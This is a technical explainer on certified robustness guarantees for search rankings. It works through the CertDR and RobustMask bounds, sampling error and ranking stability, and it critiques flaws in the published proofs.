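To guarantee that an item stays in the top K, the tolerance $\alpha$ has to depend on where the item starts. Setting $\alpha=1$ for every document would allow the documents at places K and K+1 to swap. An image at place 3 can fall seven places and still be in the top ten, but an image at place 10 can't fall at all. So Kakizaki and colleagues set $\alpha$ to K minus the item's place. They count a query as a success if at least one image of the right class is in the top K and has a certificate with that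 tolerance. Certified Recall@K is the share of successful queries.

Certified Recall@K is a weaker guarantee than certified top-K robustness in one respect, because it protects only one relevant result and the other K − 1 may all be replaced. But it takes relevance into account. A list of ten irrelevant images adds nothing to certified Recall@K, even if the list is perfectly stable.

Certified Recall@K can't fall as K rises, because an image that is certain to stay in the top three is also certain to stay in the top ten. A guarantee on the whole top-K set can be lost as K rises, as the five-document list shows between K = 3 and K = 4.

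Certified Recall@K can undercount the queries that are safe because the formula limits movement in both directions. If K is 10, an image at place 9 can rise by only one place and still pass the test. If an attack could lift it to place 5, it would fail, even though it would stay in the top ten.

The first experiments used small images, 28 or 32 pixels a side, of handwritten digits, clothes and everyday objects. With ordinary training, the deterministic test certified nothing. Training on attacked images improved resistance to actual attacks, but certified recall stayed at or near zero even for large K. Kakizaki and colleagues got much higher certified recall, especially for large K, by training the network to keep its distance limits tight. This training made retrieval on clean images less accurate, though less so as K grew.

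Training collapsed on 224×224-pixel photographs of birds, and the network produced the same output for every image. Randomized smoothing replaced the method for images of this size, with 100,000 noisy copies per image and 1,000 candidates. If the attacker changes only the query, one check takes 101,000 runs of the network, with 100,000 for the copies of the query and 1,000 for the candidates. If the attacker can change the candidates, each candidate needs its own 100,000 copies, and the total is 100,000,001 runs, including one for the query. Since the candidates' copies don't depend on the query, a system could in principle process them once and reuse the results for later searches. A cross-encoder can't do this because it needs the query for every run.

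Even 100 million runs would not be enough to determine the exact order of the 1,000 images. At 99% confidence, the paper's formula gives an estimation error of about 0.008 on distances that range from 0 to 1, so two images have to be about 0.016 apart for the system to establish which is nearer. But neighbouring images are at most about 0.001 apart on average. If they were perfectly evenly spaced, separating them all would take about 24 million copies of each image, or 24 billion runs, even without an attack.

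### How often sets and orders change

Work on other kinds of ranking suggests how much more stable a set can be than a full order. In *The General Stability of Ranking*, Chen and Jagadish (2026) studied lists ranked by a weighted sum of several attributes, such as university rankings. They changed the weights rather than the items and measured how often the result stayed the same. Users can choose which differences count, so the same measure can be applied to the top-K set, the order within the top K, or the full order.

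In one test, 30 universities were ranked on eight attributes with equal weights, then ranked again under two million random sets of weights. Only ten of those sets reproduced the full order. The same five universities filled the top five in 69.30% of draws, and at least four of them stayed there in 98.00%. The weights were drawn from the full range of possible balances between the attributes, so the test was not limited to small changes.

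A second test used 500 universities and much smaller changes to the weights, at most a tenth of the length of the original weight vector. The top 100 stayed exactly the same set in only 7.05% of draws, although on average 98.36 of the original 100 remained. Requiring even the same set can therefore be too strict for a large K, because a single new entry at place 100 counts as a failure.

These percentages describe random changes. A list that survives 99.9% of them may still fall to the one that an attacker looks for.

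In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) looked for damaging changes to the votes behind leaderboards that rank language models. On these leaderboards, people or other models compare two answers and vote for the better one, and a statistical model turns the votes into a strength score for each competitor. The researchers estimated how much each vote affected a given result, then removed or reversed the most influential ones.

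On a leaderboard of 64 models based on 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena, reversing three votes was enough to change the top model. In a separate test, 30 votes were chosen to disrupt the overall order as much as possible. Kendall's tau correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones, fell only to about 0.985, so about 15 of the 2,016 pairs of models changed order. An evaluator who looked only at tau would think the leaderboard was very stable, although three votes could change its top model.

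The results also vary greatly with K:

| Leaderboard | Votes | Removals that changed first place | Removals that changed a weaker boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 5 | 2 (K = 22) |
| MT-Bench | 3,355 | 92 | 13 (K = 2) |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 179 | 3 (K = 12) |

The boundaries in the last column aren't typical, because Oyarhoseini and colleagues picked them for being weak. But a full order is only as stable as its weakest boundary. On WebDev Arena, removing three votes changes the order, while the smallest removal the search found that changes the leader was 179 votes. The true minimum could be lower in each case, since the method relies on estimates and doesn't try every combination of votes.

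Many of the weak boundaries separate models that are practically tied, so a vote or two can swap them. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues required the newcomer to lead by more than the statistical uncertainty in both scores, they needed about 13 times as many changes on average.

*Local Stability of Rankings* (Campbell and Moskovitch, 2026) argues against reading too much into exact places. In a made-up ranking of computer science departments by publications, the leader would drop to third if it had four fewer papers in one field, but it would need to lose 17 to drop to fourth. The paper calls the top three a "dense region", a group of items so similar that their order means little. A student with offers from several departments in one such group might do better to choose by location. As with $\alpha$ in image retrieval, a move counts in the paper's stability measure only if it exceeds a chosen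 number of places.

Dense regions also suggest which K to choose, because a set guarantee is more likely to succeed when the cutoff falls in a gap between them. In the made-up ranking, K = 3 falls in a wide gap and K = 2 falls inside a group. A search engine that always shows ten results can't choose K this way, so whether place 10 falls in a gap is largely luck. Exact orders aren't always fragile, either. In the real CSRankings list of computer science departments, Campbell and Moskovitch find that most of the top ten hold their places fairly well.

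### When every place matters

A full-order guarantee would sometimes be worth having. If a competition pays a different prize for every place, each swap takes money from someone. University rankings come close to this, since falling a few places can affect a university's reputation even if it stays in the top 100.

A full-order guarantee is also useful when a list has many users. One may read three results, another ten, and a program may take the first 50. The guarantee covers them all without anyone having to know their K in advance.

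Goren and colleagues add that users may begin to distrust rankings that change quickly for no visible reason. Under a full-order guarantee, authors would also gain nothing from small manipulations, whereas a top-K guarantee still lets pages climb within the tail.

But if no permitted edit can move any page by even one place, honest authors can't move their pages up by correcting an error or replacing a confusing word either. A top-K guarantee prevents such moves only across the boundary between the top K and the rest. For search results, where many neighbouring pages are about equally useful, freezing the whole list seems too strict, because it protects differences that few readers would notice.

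Often the rewards change at only a few cutoffs in the ranking, so it is enough to guarantee who falls above each one. Chen and Jagadish give the example of a college that admits the top ten applicants and offers scholarships to the top three. Its decisions depend only on who falls above the cutoffs at K = 3 and K = 10, not on who comes first or seventh.

Each extra boundary makes the guarantee harder to meet. The All-NBA basketball awards go to 15 players in three teams of five, so the boundaries are at 5, 10 and 15. When Chen and Jagadish ranked 30 players on five statistics and varied the weights at random, the same 15 players won awards in 6.228% of draws, and all 15 also kept the same level of award in only 1.207%.

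For a search engine, guaranteeing a few boundaries could be a reasonable compromise, such as K = 1 for a featured answer and K = 10 for the first page. In the five-document list, the guarantees at K = 2 and K = 3 together fix C in third place, though A and B can still swap above it, and D and E can still swap below it.

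## How can the guarantee be proved when there are too many edits to test?

A certified top-K guarantee has to hold for every permitted edit, and nobody can test them all. If 20 words of a passage have four synonyms each, the passage has $5^{20}$ permitted versions, or about 95 trillion. Wu and colleagues' method, CertDR, instead calculates an upper limit on the score that any edit could reach, using only the scores of the unedited documents and a table of synonyms. They adapted it from the method for text classifiers in *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020).

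### Two sets for every word

CertDR defines two sets of words for each word $w$. The synonym set $S_w$ contains the words that an attacker may substitute for $w$. The perturbation set $T_w$ contains the words that the defender uses to make randomly altered copies of the document.

Ye and colleagues built both sets from word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent how words are used. Two words count as synonyms if the cosine similarity of their vectors is at least 0.8 (1 means the vectors point in the same direction). The perturbation set contains up to 100 of the nearest words linked to the original word by a chain of synonyms, so it may include words that the attacker couldn't swap in directly.

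The smoothed ranker replaces every word of a document with a random member of its perturbation set, scores the result, and averages over all possible copies:

$$\bar f(q,d)=\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\Pi_d}\,f(q,R)$$

Here $f$ is the original ranker, with scores from 0 to 1, and $R$ is a random copy. $\Pi_d$ is the distribution that makes all copies of $d$ equally likely.

Now suppose that an attacker changes "low-priced" to "cheap". The smoothed ranker will draw replacements for that word from the perturbation set of "cheap" instead of the one for "low-priced". If each set has 100 words and 95 of them are in both, 95% of the draws could just as well have come from the original text. CertDR looks for the synonym with the smallest overlap:

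$$o_w=\min_{w'\in S_w}\frac{|T_w\cap T_{w'}|}{|T_w|}$$

If the attacker changes several words, the overlaps multiply, because the smoothed ranker draws each word independently. An attacker who may replace a share $\delta$ of the $M$ words in a document can change $E=\delta M$ of them. CertDR assumes that these are the $E$ words with the smallest overlaps, and computes

$$o_d=1-\prod_{j=1}^{E}o_{w_{i_j}}$$

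where $w_{i_1}$ has the smallest overlap, $w_{i_2}$ the next smallest, and so on. $o_d$ is the largest share of a document's random copies that an edit can replace with new ones. The central theorem (Theorem 4.1 in the paper) limits the score of every permitted version $d'$:

$$\bar f(q,d')\le\min\big(\bar f(q,d)+o_d,\;1\big)$$

If a document has a smoothed score of 0.61 and the attacker can change two words, with overlaps of 0.95 and 0.93, then $o_d=1-0.95\times0.93=0.1165$, so no such edit can raise the document's score above $0.61+0.1165=0.7265$.

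The bound weakens quickly as the number of words the attacker can change increases. If the attacker can change all the words of a 58-word passage and each has an overlap of 0.95, $o_d$ is 0.95, and the theorem guarantees almost nothing. With a limit of five words, $o_d$ would be 0.23. For a web document of 1,129 words, the average length in one of Wu and colleagues' two datasets, an overlap of 0.999 for every word would still give an $o_d$ of 0.68.

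The method can still certify some lists in which the attacker may change every word, because many words can have an overlap of exactly 1. Words without synonyms have this overlap. So do words whose whole network of synonyms has at most 100 members, since Ye and colleagues give every word in such a network the same perturbation set. Swapping one word in the network for another then has no effect on the smoothed score, however sensitive the original ranker is to the change.

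Larger perturbation sets overlap more, but they also put stranger words into the copies. Ye and colleagues measured the effect on a movie review classifier. With at most 20 words per set, it classified 88.5% of the reviews correctly and had a certificate for 65.6%. With 100 words per set, accuracy barely changed, at 88.1%, and the certified share rose to 81.2%. With 1,000 words, accuracy fell to 67.5% and the certified share to 65.1%.

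### The worst ranker that fits the average

The theorem holds for any ranker with scores from 0 to 1, including a neural network that nobody understands. The only thing known about the ranker is the average score it gives the document's random copies, so the proof considers the worst ranker that could produce that average.

In the example with two replaceable words, suppose each perturbation set has 100 members. The original document and the edited one then each have 100 × 100 = 10,000 possible copies. They share 95 × 93 = 8,835 copies, so the edit removes 1,165 copies and adds 1,165 new ones.

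The original copies average 0.61, so their scores add up to 6,100. In the edited document's total, the shared copies can contribute at most 6,100 points and the 1,165 new copies at most 1 point each. Its average therefore can't exceed 0.7265 under any ranker. It reaches that limit if the copies that disappear all scored 0 and the new copies all score 1.

Wu and colleagues express the same argument as an optimization problem. They find the highest average that the edited document could get from any function that has values between 0 and 1 and gives the original document its observed average. Randomized smoothing for images uses similar reasoning. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) add random noise to the pixels and look for the classifier that an attacker could fool most easily among all those that agree with the observed votes.

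The theorem assumes that a word and its synonyms have perturbation sets of the same size. If the sizes differ, the guarantee can fail. Suppose the set for "low-priced" contains only "low-priced" and "cheap", while the set for "cheap" also contains "inexpensive" and "budget". Both words in the first set are also in the second, so "low-priced" has an overlap of 1, and according to the formula, replacing it with "cheap" cannot raise the score. But if the ranker gives a score of 1 to copies with "inexpensive" or "budget" and 0 to the others, the replacement raises the average from 0 to 0.5.

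Ye and colleagues' networks satisfy the assumption because all the words in a network get sets of equal size. Wu and colleagues describe choosing the nearest neighbours from each word's own synonym set, which doesn't ensure equal sizes when some words have few synonyms. They also mention synonym networks, so their program may make the sets equal as Ye and colleagues do. Anyone who reuses the method should check that the sets are equal in size, because the certificates are valid only if they are.

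### What "tight" means

Wu and colleagues also prove that their bound is tight. For any document and any average score, there is some ranker for which the best edit reaches the bound exactly. The ranker in the example above, which gives 0 to every copy that disappears and 1 to every new copy, shows how. (The printed proof appears to have swapped the rankers for its two cases, and in one case it asks for a set of copies larger than the set that must contain it. The corresponding proof by Ye and colleagues has the right construction, and the theorem holds.)

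Tightness means that nobody can improve the formula while using only the average score and the overlaps, but real rankers may still stay far from the bound. A ranker that scores "cheap flights" at 0 and "inexpensive flights" at 1 would be useless, and a trained model is unlikely to behave like that. The theorem also covers only a single document, so it doesn't show that the test for a whole list is the best possible.

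More information about the ranker can give a better bound. In *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) studied image classifiers that average their confidence scores over noisy copies of each image. Using the distribution of the scores as well as their average gave them much stronger certificates on two standard image datasets.

The idea also applies to CertDR, although Wu and colleagues do not use it. If all 10,000 copies of the original document score exactly 0.61, the edited document loses 0.61 for each of the 1,165 copies that disappear. It can then gain at most 0.1165 × (1 − 0.61) = 0.045, instead of 0.1165. In general, one can subtract what the lowest-scoring copies, up to a share $o_d$ of the total, contribute to the average score, since losing exactly those copies is the best case for the attacker. The system has already scored the copies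 needed for this, but the sampling error would have to be worked out again.

### From one document to the whole list

By the theorem, no tail document can reach the score of $d_K$, the document at place K, if

$$\bar f(q,d_K)>\max_{d\in L_q[K+1:]}\big(\bar f(q,d)+o_d\big)$$

Wu and colleagues use the quicker margin test instead. They combine the score of $d_{K+1}$ with the largest $o_d$ anywhere in the tail, and certify the list if

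$$\Delta L_q=m_K-\max_{d\in L_q[K+1:]}o_d>0$$

Here $m_K$ is the boundary margin in smoothed scores. It has to be larger than the largest gain the theorem allows any tail document. Suppose the documents at places K and K+1 score 0.82 and 0.61, and the largest $o_d$ in the tail is 0.1165. Then $\Delta L_q=0.21-0.1165=0.0935$, which is positive, so the list passes, at least if the scores are exact.

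Like any margin test, this one can reject a safe list. Suppose the ranking also has a document at place 60 with a score of 0.30 and an $o_d$ of 0.40, perhaps because it is longer and has more replaceable words. It can reach at most 0.70, so it cannot overtake a document that scores 0.82. But the simplified test adds its 0.40 to the runner-up's 0.61, gets a margin of 0.82 − 1.01 = −0.19 and rejects the list. Adding each document's $o_d$ to its own score instead gives ceilings of 0.7265 and 0.70, so the list still passes by 0.0935.

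This document-by-document test appears in Wu and colleagues' derivation, one line before the version they use. It takes little extra computation, because the system already has to estimate every candidate's smoothed score to sort them. The test would probably help most with long lists whose documents vary widely in length.

### Where the 0.086 comes from

CertDR estimates each smoothed score from 1,000 random copies, and Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of a large error. If an estimate is the average of $n$ independent values between 0 and 1, the probability that it is too high by $t$ or more is at most $e^{-2nt^2}$, and the same limit applies to the probability that it is too low by $t$ or more.

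The test goes wrong in the dangerous direction if the score of $d_K$ comes out too high or the score of $d_{K+1}$ comes out too low. To keep the total risk at 5%, allow 2.5% for each:

$$e^{-2nt^2}=0.025\quad\Rightarrow\quad t=\sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{2n}}\approx0.043\text{ for }n=1000$$

Both errors may happen at once, so the test must subtract twice this amount, or 0.086. In the example, 0.0935 − 0.086 leaves 0.0075, so the test narrowly certifies the list.

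More copies would reduce the error, but slowly, in inverse proportion to the square root of their number. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* gives 100,000 model runs per input as the usual practice for certified classifiers. With that many copies, the allowance would fall from 0.086 to 0.0086. The same paper proposes drawing copies only until the answer is clear, using statistical bounds that stay valid however often the system checks the running result. This could save a lot of computation on lists with wide margins. If a margin of 0.50 remained after subtracting $o_d$, 30 copies of each of the two documents would be enough by Hoeffding's inequality.

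The allowance of 0.086 also limits how many certificates a list can get. The 99 margins in a list of 100 candidates add up to at most 1, so no more than 11 of them can exceed 0.086. Even if synonyms had no effect on the ranker, a list could get a certificate for at most 11 of the 99 possible values of K. With 100,000 copies, this limit would disappear.

### Are two error bounds enough?

The same random copies that supply the scores of $d_K$ and $d_{K+1}$ also determine which documents are at places K and K+1, but the calculation above treats those two documents as known in advance. Another tail document could have a higher smoothed score than $d_{K+1}$ but, by chance, a lower estimate from its 1,000 copies, and the two error bounds don't cover it.

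Cohen and colleagues faced a similar problem with images. Their program uses 100 noisy copies of an image to pick the most likely label, then 100,000 fresh ones to estimate that label's probability. That estimate also limits every other label, because the probabilities add up to 1. If the top label has at least 80%, no other label can have more than 20%. Relevance scores don't add up to 1, so a low score for one document puts no limit on another.

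The simplest way to get a valid 95% guarantee is to bound the errors of all 100 candidates together. The tail documents need upper bounds, and the top K need lower bounds because each must stay ahead. This replaces $\ln 40$ in the formula with $\ln(100/0.05)=\ln 2000$, which raises the allowance from 0.086 to 0.123. The example list would then lose its certificate, since 0.0935 is less than 0.123. Using about 1,740 copies of each document instead of 1,000 would restore it.

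Wu and colleagues use a formula from Ye and colleagues that includes the number of labels. Setting this number to 2 gives exactly their 0.086, which suggests that they counted two documents instead of 100. This leaves a gap in the proof of the 95% figure, but it probably didn't produce many wrong certificates. Hoeffding's inequality allows for scores that jump between 0 and 1 from copy to copy. If the scores of a document's copies have a standard deviation of 0.1, the average of 1,000 copies has a standard deviation of only about 0.003. An error of 0.043 is then practically impossible for any of the 100 documents.

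### How many lists got a certificate

Wu and colleagues tested CertDR in 2022 on two collections from MS MARCO, a benchmark built from real queries to the Bing search engine. One has full web documents and the other has passages of 58 words on average. They took 200 queries from each, and ranked 100 candidates per query with three models: BM25, an older neural ranker called Duet, and BERT. The attacker could replace any number of words with synonyms. The certified robust query rate, or CRQ, is the share of queries whose list passes the test. The table shows it in percent:

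| Ranker and collection | K = 1 | K = 4 | K = 5 | K = 10 | K = 20 | K = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, passages | 14.0 | 7.5 | 15.0 | 9.5 | 3.0 | 0 |
| BERT, documents | 15.5 | 10.0 | 13.0 | 3.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Duet, passages | 7.0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Duet, documents | 9.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| BM25, passages | 12.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| BM25, documents | 3.0 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

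Even in the best case, about 85% of the lists got no certificate. For the first page of ten results, BERT got certificates for 9.5% of the passage lists (19 of 200) and 3.0% of the document lists (6 of 200). The rates mostly fall as K grows, but they can also rise, as they do from 7.5% at K = 4 to 15.0% at K = 5, because each K has its own margin.

Ye and colleagues had certified 87.35% of movie reviews with BERT. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference partly to ranking being a harder task and partly to the guarantee having to cover a whole list. The score margins seem to matter most. A classifier may put nearly all its confidence on "positive" for a rave review, but the documents at places 10 and 11 are often about equally relevant, so a good ranker should give them similar scores.

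Some of the other lists may be safe too, because CertDR assumes the worst possible ranker, combines one document's score with another's $o_d$, and subtracts a generous allowance for sampling error.

The comparison between rankers also needs caution. Wu and colleagues conclude that BERT is generally the most robust of the three. They suggest that BM25's word statistics may be harder to attack, because BM25 keeps a small positive rate at large K when the neural models drop to zero. But that rate, 0.5%, is one query out of 200, too few to support an explanation.

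CRQ also depends on how widely a ranker spreads its scores. Dividing every score by ten would change no rankings and make no edit more effective, but the margins would shrink to a tenth while $o_d$ stayed the same, so every certificate would be lost. A model trained to give scores close to 0 or 1 therefore has an advantage over one whose scores are bunched together, even if both rank the documents identically.

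The 95% confidence level is another reason not to read much into the smallest rates. At that level, 200 lists could produce about ten mistaken certificates, more than BERT's total of six on web documents at K = 10. The true number of mistakes is probably close to zero, for the reason given above, but the confidence level doesn't establish this. Cohen and colleagues allowed only a 0.1% risk of error per image.

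### The price in search quality

Smoothing makes the ranker less accurate. On web documents, it lowered BERT's MRR@10 from 0.4428 to 0.2259 when the model had not been trained on copies with randomly substituted synonyms. Wu and colleagues therefore trained the model on such copies to score a relevant document's copy above an irrelevant one's. This raised MRR@10 to 0.3635, still 18% below the original.

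*RobustMask* repeated the comparison on passages with a different BERT ranker and found a smaller loss. On the standard MS MARCO queries, MRR@10 fell from 34.3 to 31.9 on a scale of 0 to 100. On TREC DL 2019, a smaller set of queries that experts judged in more detail, the score fell from 85.7 to 77.4.

Every user gets results from the weaker, smoothed ranker, whether or not their query gets a certificate. On web documents with K = 10, only six of its 200 lists were certified. For an ordinary search engine, this would be a bad trade-off unless the smoothed ranker also resists attacks on the lists it can't certify.

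### What the attack tests measured

To test CertDR in practice, Wu and colleagues attacked it with *PRADA* (2022), a synonym attack that some of them had helped develop. The attacker trains an imitation of the ranker and uses it to find the words that matter most for a document's rank, up to 50 in a web document and 20 in a passage. The attacker then tries replacing these words one at a time and keeps each replacement only if the document rises in the real ranking.

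In the original experiments, the researchers attacked nine documents for each of 200 queries, one from each block of ten between places 11 and 100. They counted an attack as a success if the document rose by even one place.

For CertDR, Wu and colleagues report a "conditional success rate". It also counts any rise, but only on lists that have a certificate:

| Success rate of the attack (%) | Web documents | Passages |
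|---|---|---|
| No defence, all lists | 96.7 | 91.4 |
| Extra training on random synonym swaps, all lists | 57.0 | 64.6 |
| CertDR, certified lists only | 40.0 | 57.4 |

The 40.0% includes attacks that only moved a text up within the tail, so it is not the share of attacks that broke a certificate. The certificates were for K = 10 on web documents and K = 5 on passages.

The table also doesn't show that CertDR is a better defence than extra training. Its figures exclude every list that failed the test, including about 97% of the web document lists. The certified lists all have an unusually wide margin at place K, and they may differ from the rest in other ways that make documents easier or harder to move. The 40.0% would also rest on only about 54 attacks, from six certified lists with nine attacked documents in each. The figure for passages has a firmer basis, since 30 lists had certificates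 at K = 5.

A fairer test would attack the same lists under each defence and count how many documents enter the top K. The count should be zero or very close to it on certified lists, which would also help check the program. For uncertified lists, the count would show whether smoothing gives any practical protection beyond what CertDR can prove. Wu and colleagues don't report either count.

### Knowing the attacker's synonyms

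In these experiments, Wu and colleagues built the perturbation sets from the synonym sets of the attack they were defending against. *RobustMask* calls it unrealistic to assume that a defender knows the attacker's synonyms, since real attackers don't publish their word lists.

The proof still holds if the defender's list is longer than the attacker's, as long as it contains every replacement the attacker will use. A defender could therefore compile a very broad list without knowing anything about the attacker.

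However, a longer synonym list makes certificates harder to get. The overlap $o_w$ is the minimum over all the synonyms of a word, so adding a synonym can lower it but never raise it. *PRADA* accepts words with a cosine similarity of 0.5 or more, whereas Ye and colleagues require 0.8. To cover both, a defender would have to include many loose synonyms, including some that change the meaning of the text. Human judges in the *PRADA* study gave the edited documents an average of 1.37 for keeping the original meaning, where 2 means fully consistent and 1 means partly consistent.

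A single word that isn't on the list can void the guarantee. Suppose the attacker in the two-word example also replaces a third word with a misspelling whose perturbation set doesn't overlap with the original word's. The product of the overlaps becomes 0.95 × 0.93 × 0 = 0, so $o_d$ is 1 and the theorem puts no limit on the document's score. If the third overlap were 0.5, $o_d$ would be 0.56, still far more than the margin of 0.21. The document might not rise in either case, but the certificate no longer rules it out.

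Ye and colleagues left such "out-of-list" attacks for future work. They suggested adding a placeholder for unknown words to every synonym set as a naive first step.

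## Can the guarantee cover edits that use any words?

CertDR's certificates hold only if the defender's synonym list contains every replacement the attacker uses. *RobustMask* (December 2025) doesn't need a list. It lets the attacker replace up to R words of a document with anything, including misspellings and words that change the meaning. But R has to be small, whereas CertDR can let the attacker replace every word. RobustMask's method can provide valid certificates, but the published proof contains an error that makes its guarantee far too strong.

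### Hiding words instead of swapping them

The smoothed ranker again averages the scores of many random copies of a document. In each copy, it replaces a fixed share of the words, called the masking rate, with a placeholder. At a masking rate of 60%, each copy of a 58-word passage hides 35 words and shows 23. If an attacker changes one word, about 60% of the copies hide it, and those copies are the same as they would be without the change.

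BERT is well suited to this because it was pretrained partly to predict hidden words, which were marked with the same placeholder. *RobustMask* also trains its BERT ranker on masked passages, teaching it to identify the more relevant of two passages for a query. The ranker is still pointwise, meaning it scores each passage separately, so a certificate only has to compare scores.

The idea comes from work on images. In *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, Levine and Feizi (2019) hid most of the pixels in pictures of handwritten digits, which let them certify the labels of more than half the pictures against any change to eight pixels. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023) applied the method to text classifiers in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*.

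### How far can a score rise?

Suppose a document has $T$ words, each copy shows $k$ of them, and the attacker changes $R$. There are $\binom{T}{k}$ equally likely ways to choose the visible words, and $\binom{T-R}{k}$ of them avoid all the edited words. The share of copies that show at least one edited word is therefore

$$\Delta=1-\frac{\binom{T-R}{k}}{\binom{T}{k}}$$

The remaining copies are the same before and after the edit, so they can't change the average. Let $b'$ be the average score of the edited document's copies that show an edited word, and $b$ the average score of the original's copies with the same positions visible. Then

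$$\bar f(q,d')-\bar f(q,d)=\Delta\,(b'-b)\le\Delta$$

The last step holds because scores run from 0 to 1. Levine and Feizi prove the same bound for the share of copies that get a particular label.

For a passage of 58 words, Δ has these values:

| Masking rate | Visible words | R = 1 | R = 2 | R = 3 | R = 6 | R = 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 41 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 60% | 23 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
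| 90% | 6 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.89 |

If we ignore sampling error for now, a list passes when its boundary margin is larger than the largest Δ in the tail. At 90% masking, protection against one edited word requires a margin of just over 0.10, which some lists will have. Protection against six requires a margin of about half the scale. For 17 words, or 30% of the passage, the document at place K would need to score about 0.95 and the next one about 0.05. Even if each masked copy kept only one word, protection against 17 edited words would require a margin of more than 17/58, or 0.29.

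The margins in a list add up to at most 1, so a list can get a certificate for at most one value of K at 30% masking and two at 60%.

Like CertDR's bound, this one is tight. Suppose a ranker scores a copy 1 if the word "inexpensive" appears in it unmasked, and 0 otherwise. A passage without that word has an average score of 0. If the attacker replaces one of the passage's words with "inexpensive", the new word is unmasked in 40% of the copies at 60% masking, so the average rises to 0.40, which is exactly Δ. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2020) show something similar for classifiers that return the k most likely labels in *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations*. Without assumptions about the classifier, nobody can extend their guarantee by more than one pixel.

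### The mistake in the published proof

Theorem 1 in *RobustMask* gives a different bound:

$$\bar f(q,d')-\bar f(q,d)<\alpha\,\beta\,\Delta,\qquad\alpha=\frac{1}{\binom{T}{k}}$$

Here β is the ranker's average score on masked copies of the edited document, so it is at most 1. For 58 words with 23 visible, $\binom{T}{k}$ is about 8.8 quadrillion. By the theorem, changing one word should therefore raise the score by less than 0.0000000000000001. The "inexpensive" ranker is a counterexample, since its score rises by 0.40.

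The proof starts correctly. It writes both averages as sums over all possible masks, cancels the terms for masks that hide every edited word, and drops a negative term. This leaves a sum over the masks that show at least one edited word, each with probability α. There are Δ/α such masks, so their probabilities add up to Δ. The paper then multiplies this total by α again, although Δ already includes that factor.

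Without α, the bound is βΔ, which is valid if β means $b'$, the average score of the attacker's copies that show an edited word. But the defender doesn't have the attacker's text and so can't measure $b'$. The algorithm in *RobustMask* picks random positions in the original document, treats them as if someone had edited them, and averages the scores of the original's copies that show those positions, so it estimates $b$ rather than $b'$.

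For a tail document, the two can be very different. Suppose its original copies score 0.10 on average and Δ is 0.40. The estimate then gives a bound of 0.04, but an attacker who finds a word that the ranker scores highly could raise the score by up to 0.36 if all the original's copies score the same, or by up to 0.40 if the copies that show the edited position scored 0. Tail documents tend to have low scores, so the estimate tends to be lowest where an attacker can raise the score the most.

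*RobustMask* supports the estimate with an experiment on 100 examples, in which β came very close to the average over all copies once enough words counted as edited. This has to happen because, when many words are edited, nearly every copy shows at least one of them, so the two averages cover nearly the same copies. The experiment used random positions, so it can't show what a deliberate attack would do.

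The estimate comes from Zeng and colleagues, and it makes more sense in their setting, where the attacker wants to lower the share of copies that get the correct label. That share falls by Δ(b − b′), which is at most Δb, so the original text is the right one to measure. However, they average over random choices of words, but an attacker can choose the words that matter most. They simplify further by using the share of all copies with the correct label, as does *MaskPure* (2024), a later defence for text classifiers.

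The simplified rule can produce a false certificate. Suppose 80% of the copies get the correct label and Δ is 0.35. The rule then puts the correct share after the attack at 0.80 − 0.80 × 0.35 = 0.52, still a majority. But if every copy that shows the attacked words was correct before the attack, the correct share can fall to 0.80 − 0.35 = 0.45, less than a majority. The error is fairly small in classification, where a text needs a large majority to get a certificate and β is therefore close to 1, but ranking has no such safeguard.

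The safe choice is to set β to 1, as Levine and Feizi effectively do. *RobustMask* presents its smaller β as an improvement on this. The original text's scores can tighten the bound, but by subtraction, as in CertDR.

The paper has some smaller problems too:

- The proof leaves out the "1 −" in Δ, which turns it into the chance that a copy hides every edited word. The theorem itself has the right formula.
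- The test for the whole list uses the bound for the document at place K+1, but Δ depends on a document's length. With 90% masking and six edited words, it is 0.52 for a 20-word passage and 0.50 for a 58-word one. If the limit is 30% of the words, the gap is much larger, at 0.52 against 0.89. The test should use the largest Δ in the tail, as CertDR does with its own bound.
- The certification algorithm compares estimated averages without any allowance for sampling error. With 1,000 copies, Wu and colleagues' allowance of 0.086 would apply here too, so protection against one edited word at 90% masking would take a margin of about 0.19.

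These problems are all easy to fix. The corrected method gives a valid certificate without needing a synonym list, but it requires much larger margins than the paper implies.

The reported experiments don't match the printed formula. Under that formula, the test only checks that the document at place K scores at least as high as the one at K+1. Every sorted list passes, for any number of edits, even if an author copies the top-ranked document word for word. But *RobustMask* reports that 58% of lists pass at K = 10. Its program must therefore use another formula or take the order of the documents from somewhere other than the smoothed scores.

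The code would settle this. If it uses Δ alone and allows for sampling error elsewhere, the certificates are valid and only the write-up needs correcting. If it multiplies Δ by the estimated β, the results are rough estimates of robustness and don't prove anything about the worst edit. If it includes α, the 58% measures something other than resistance to edits. As of January 2026, the paper's submission record listed only the original version of 29 December 2025 and no link to code. Research on ranking attacks has continued in 2026, but there doesn't seem to be a corrected proof or a new certificate of this kind.

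### Why more masking gives fewer but stronger certificates

The certified radius of a list is the largest number of edited words for which the list still passes the test. *RobustMask* reports that a higher masking rate increases the average radius but lowers the share of lists with a certificate.

Hiding more words makes each copy less likely to show an edited word, so Δ falls. But it also leaves the ranker less text for distinguishing good documents from mediocre ones, so the margins tend to shrink.

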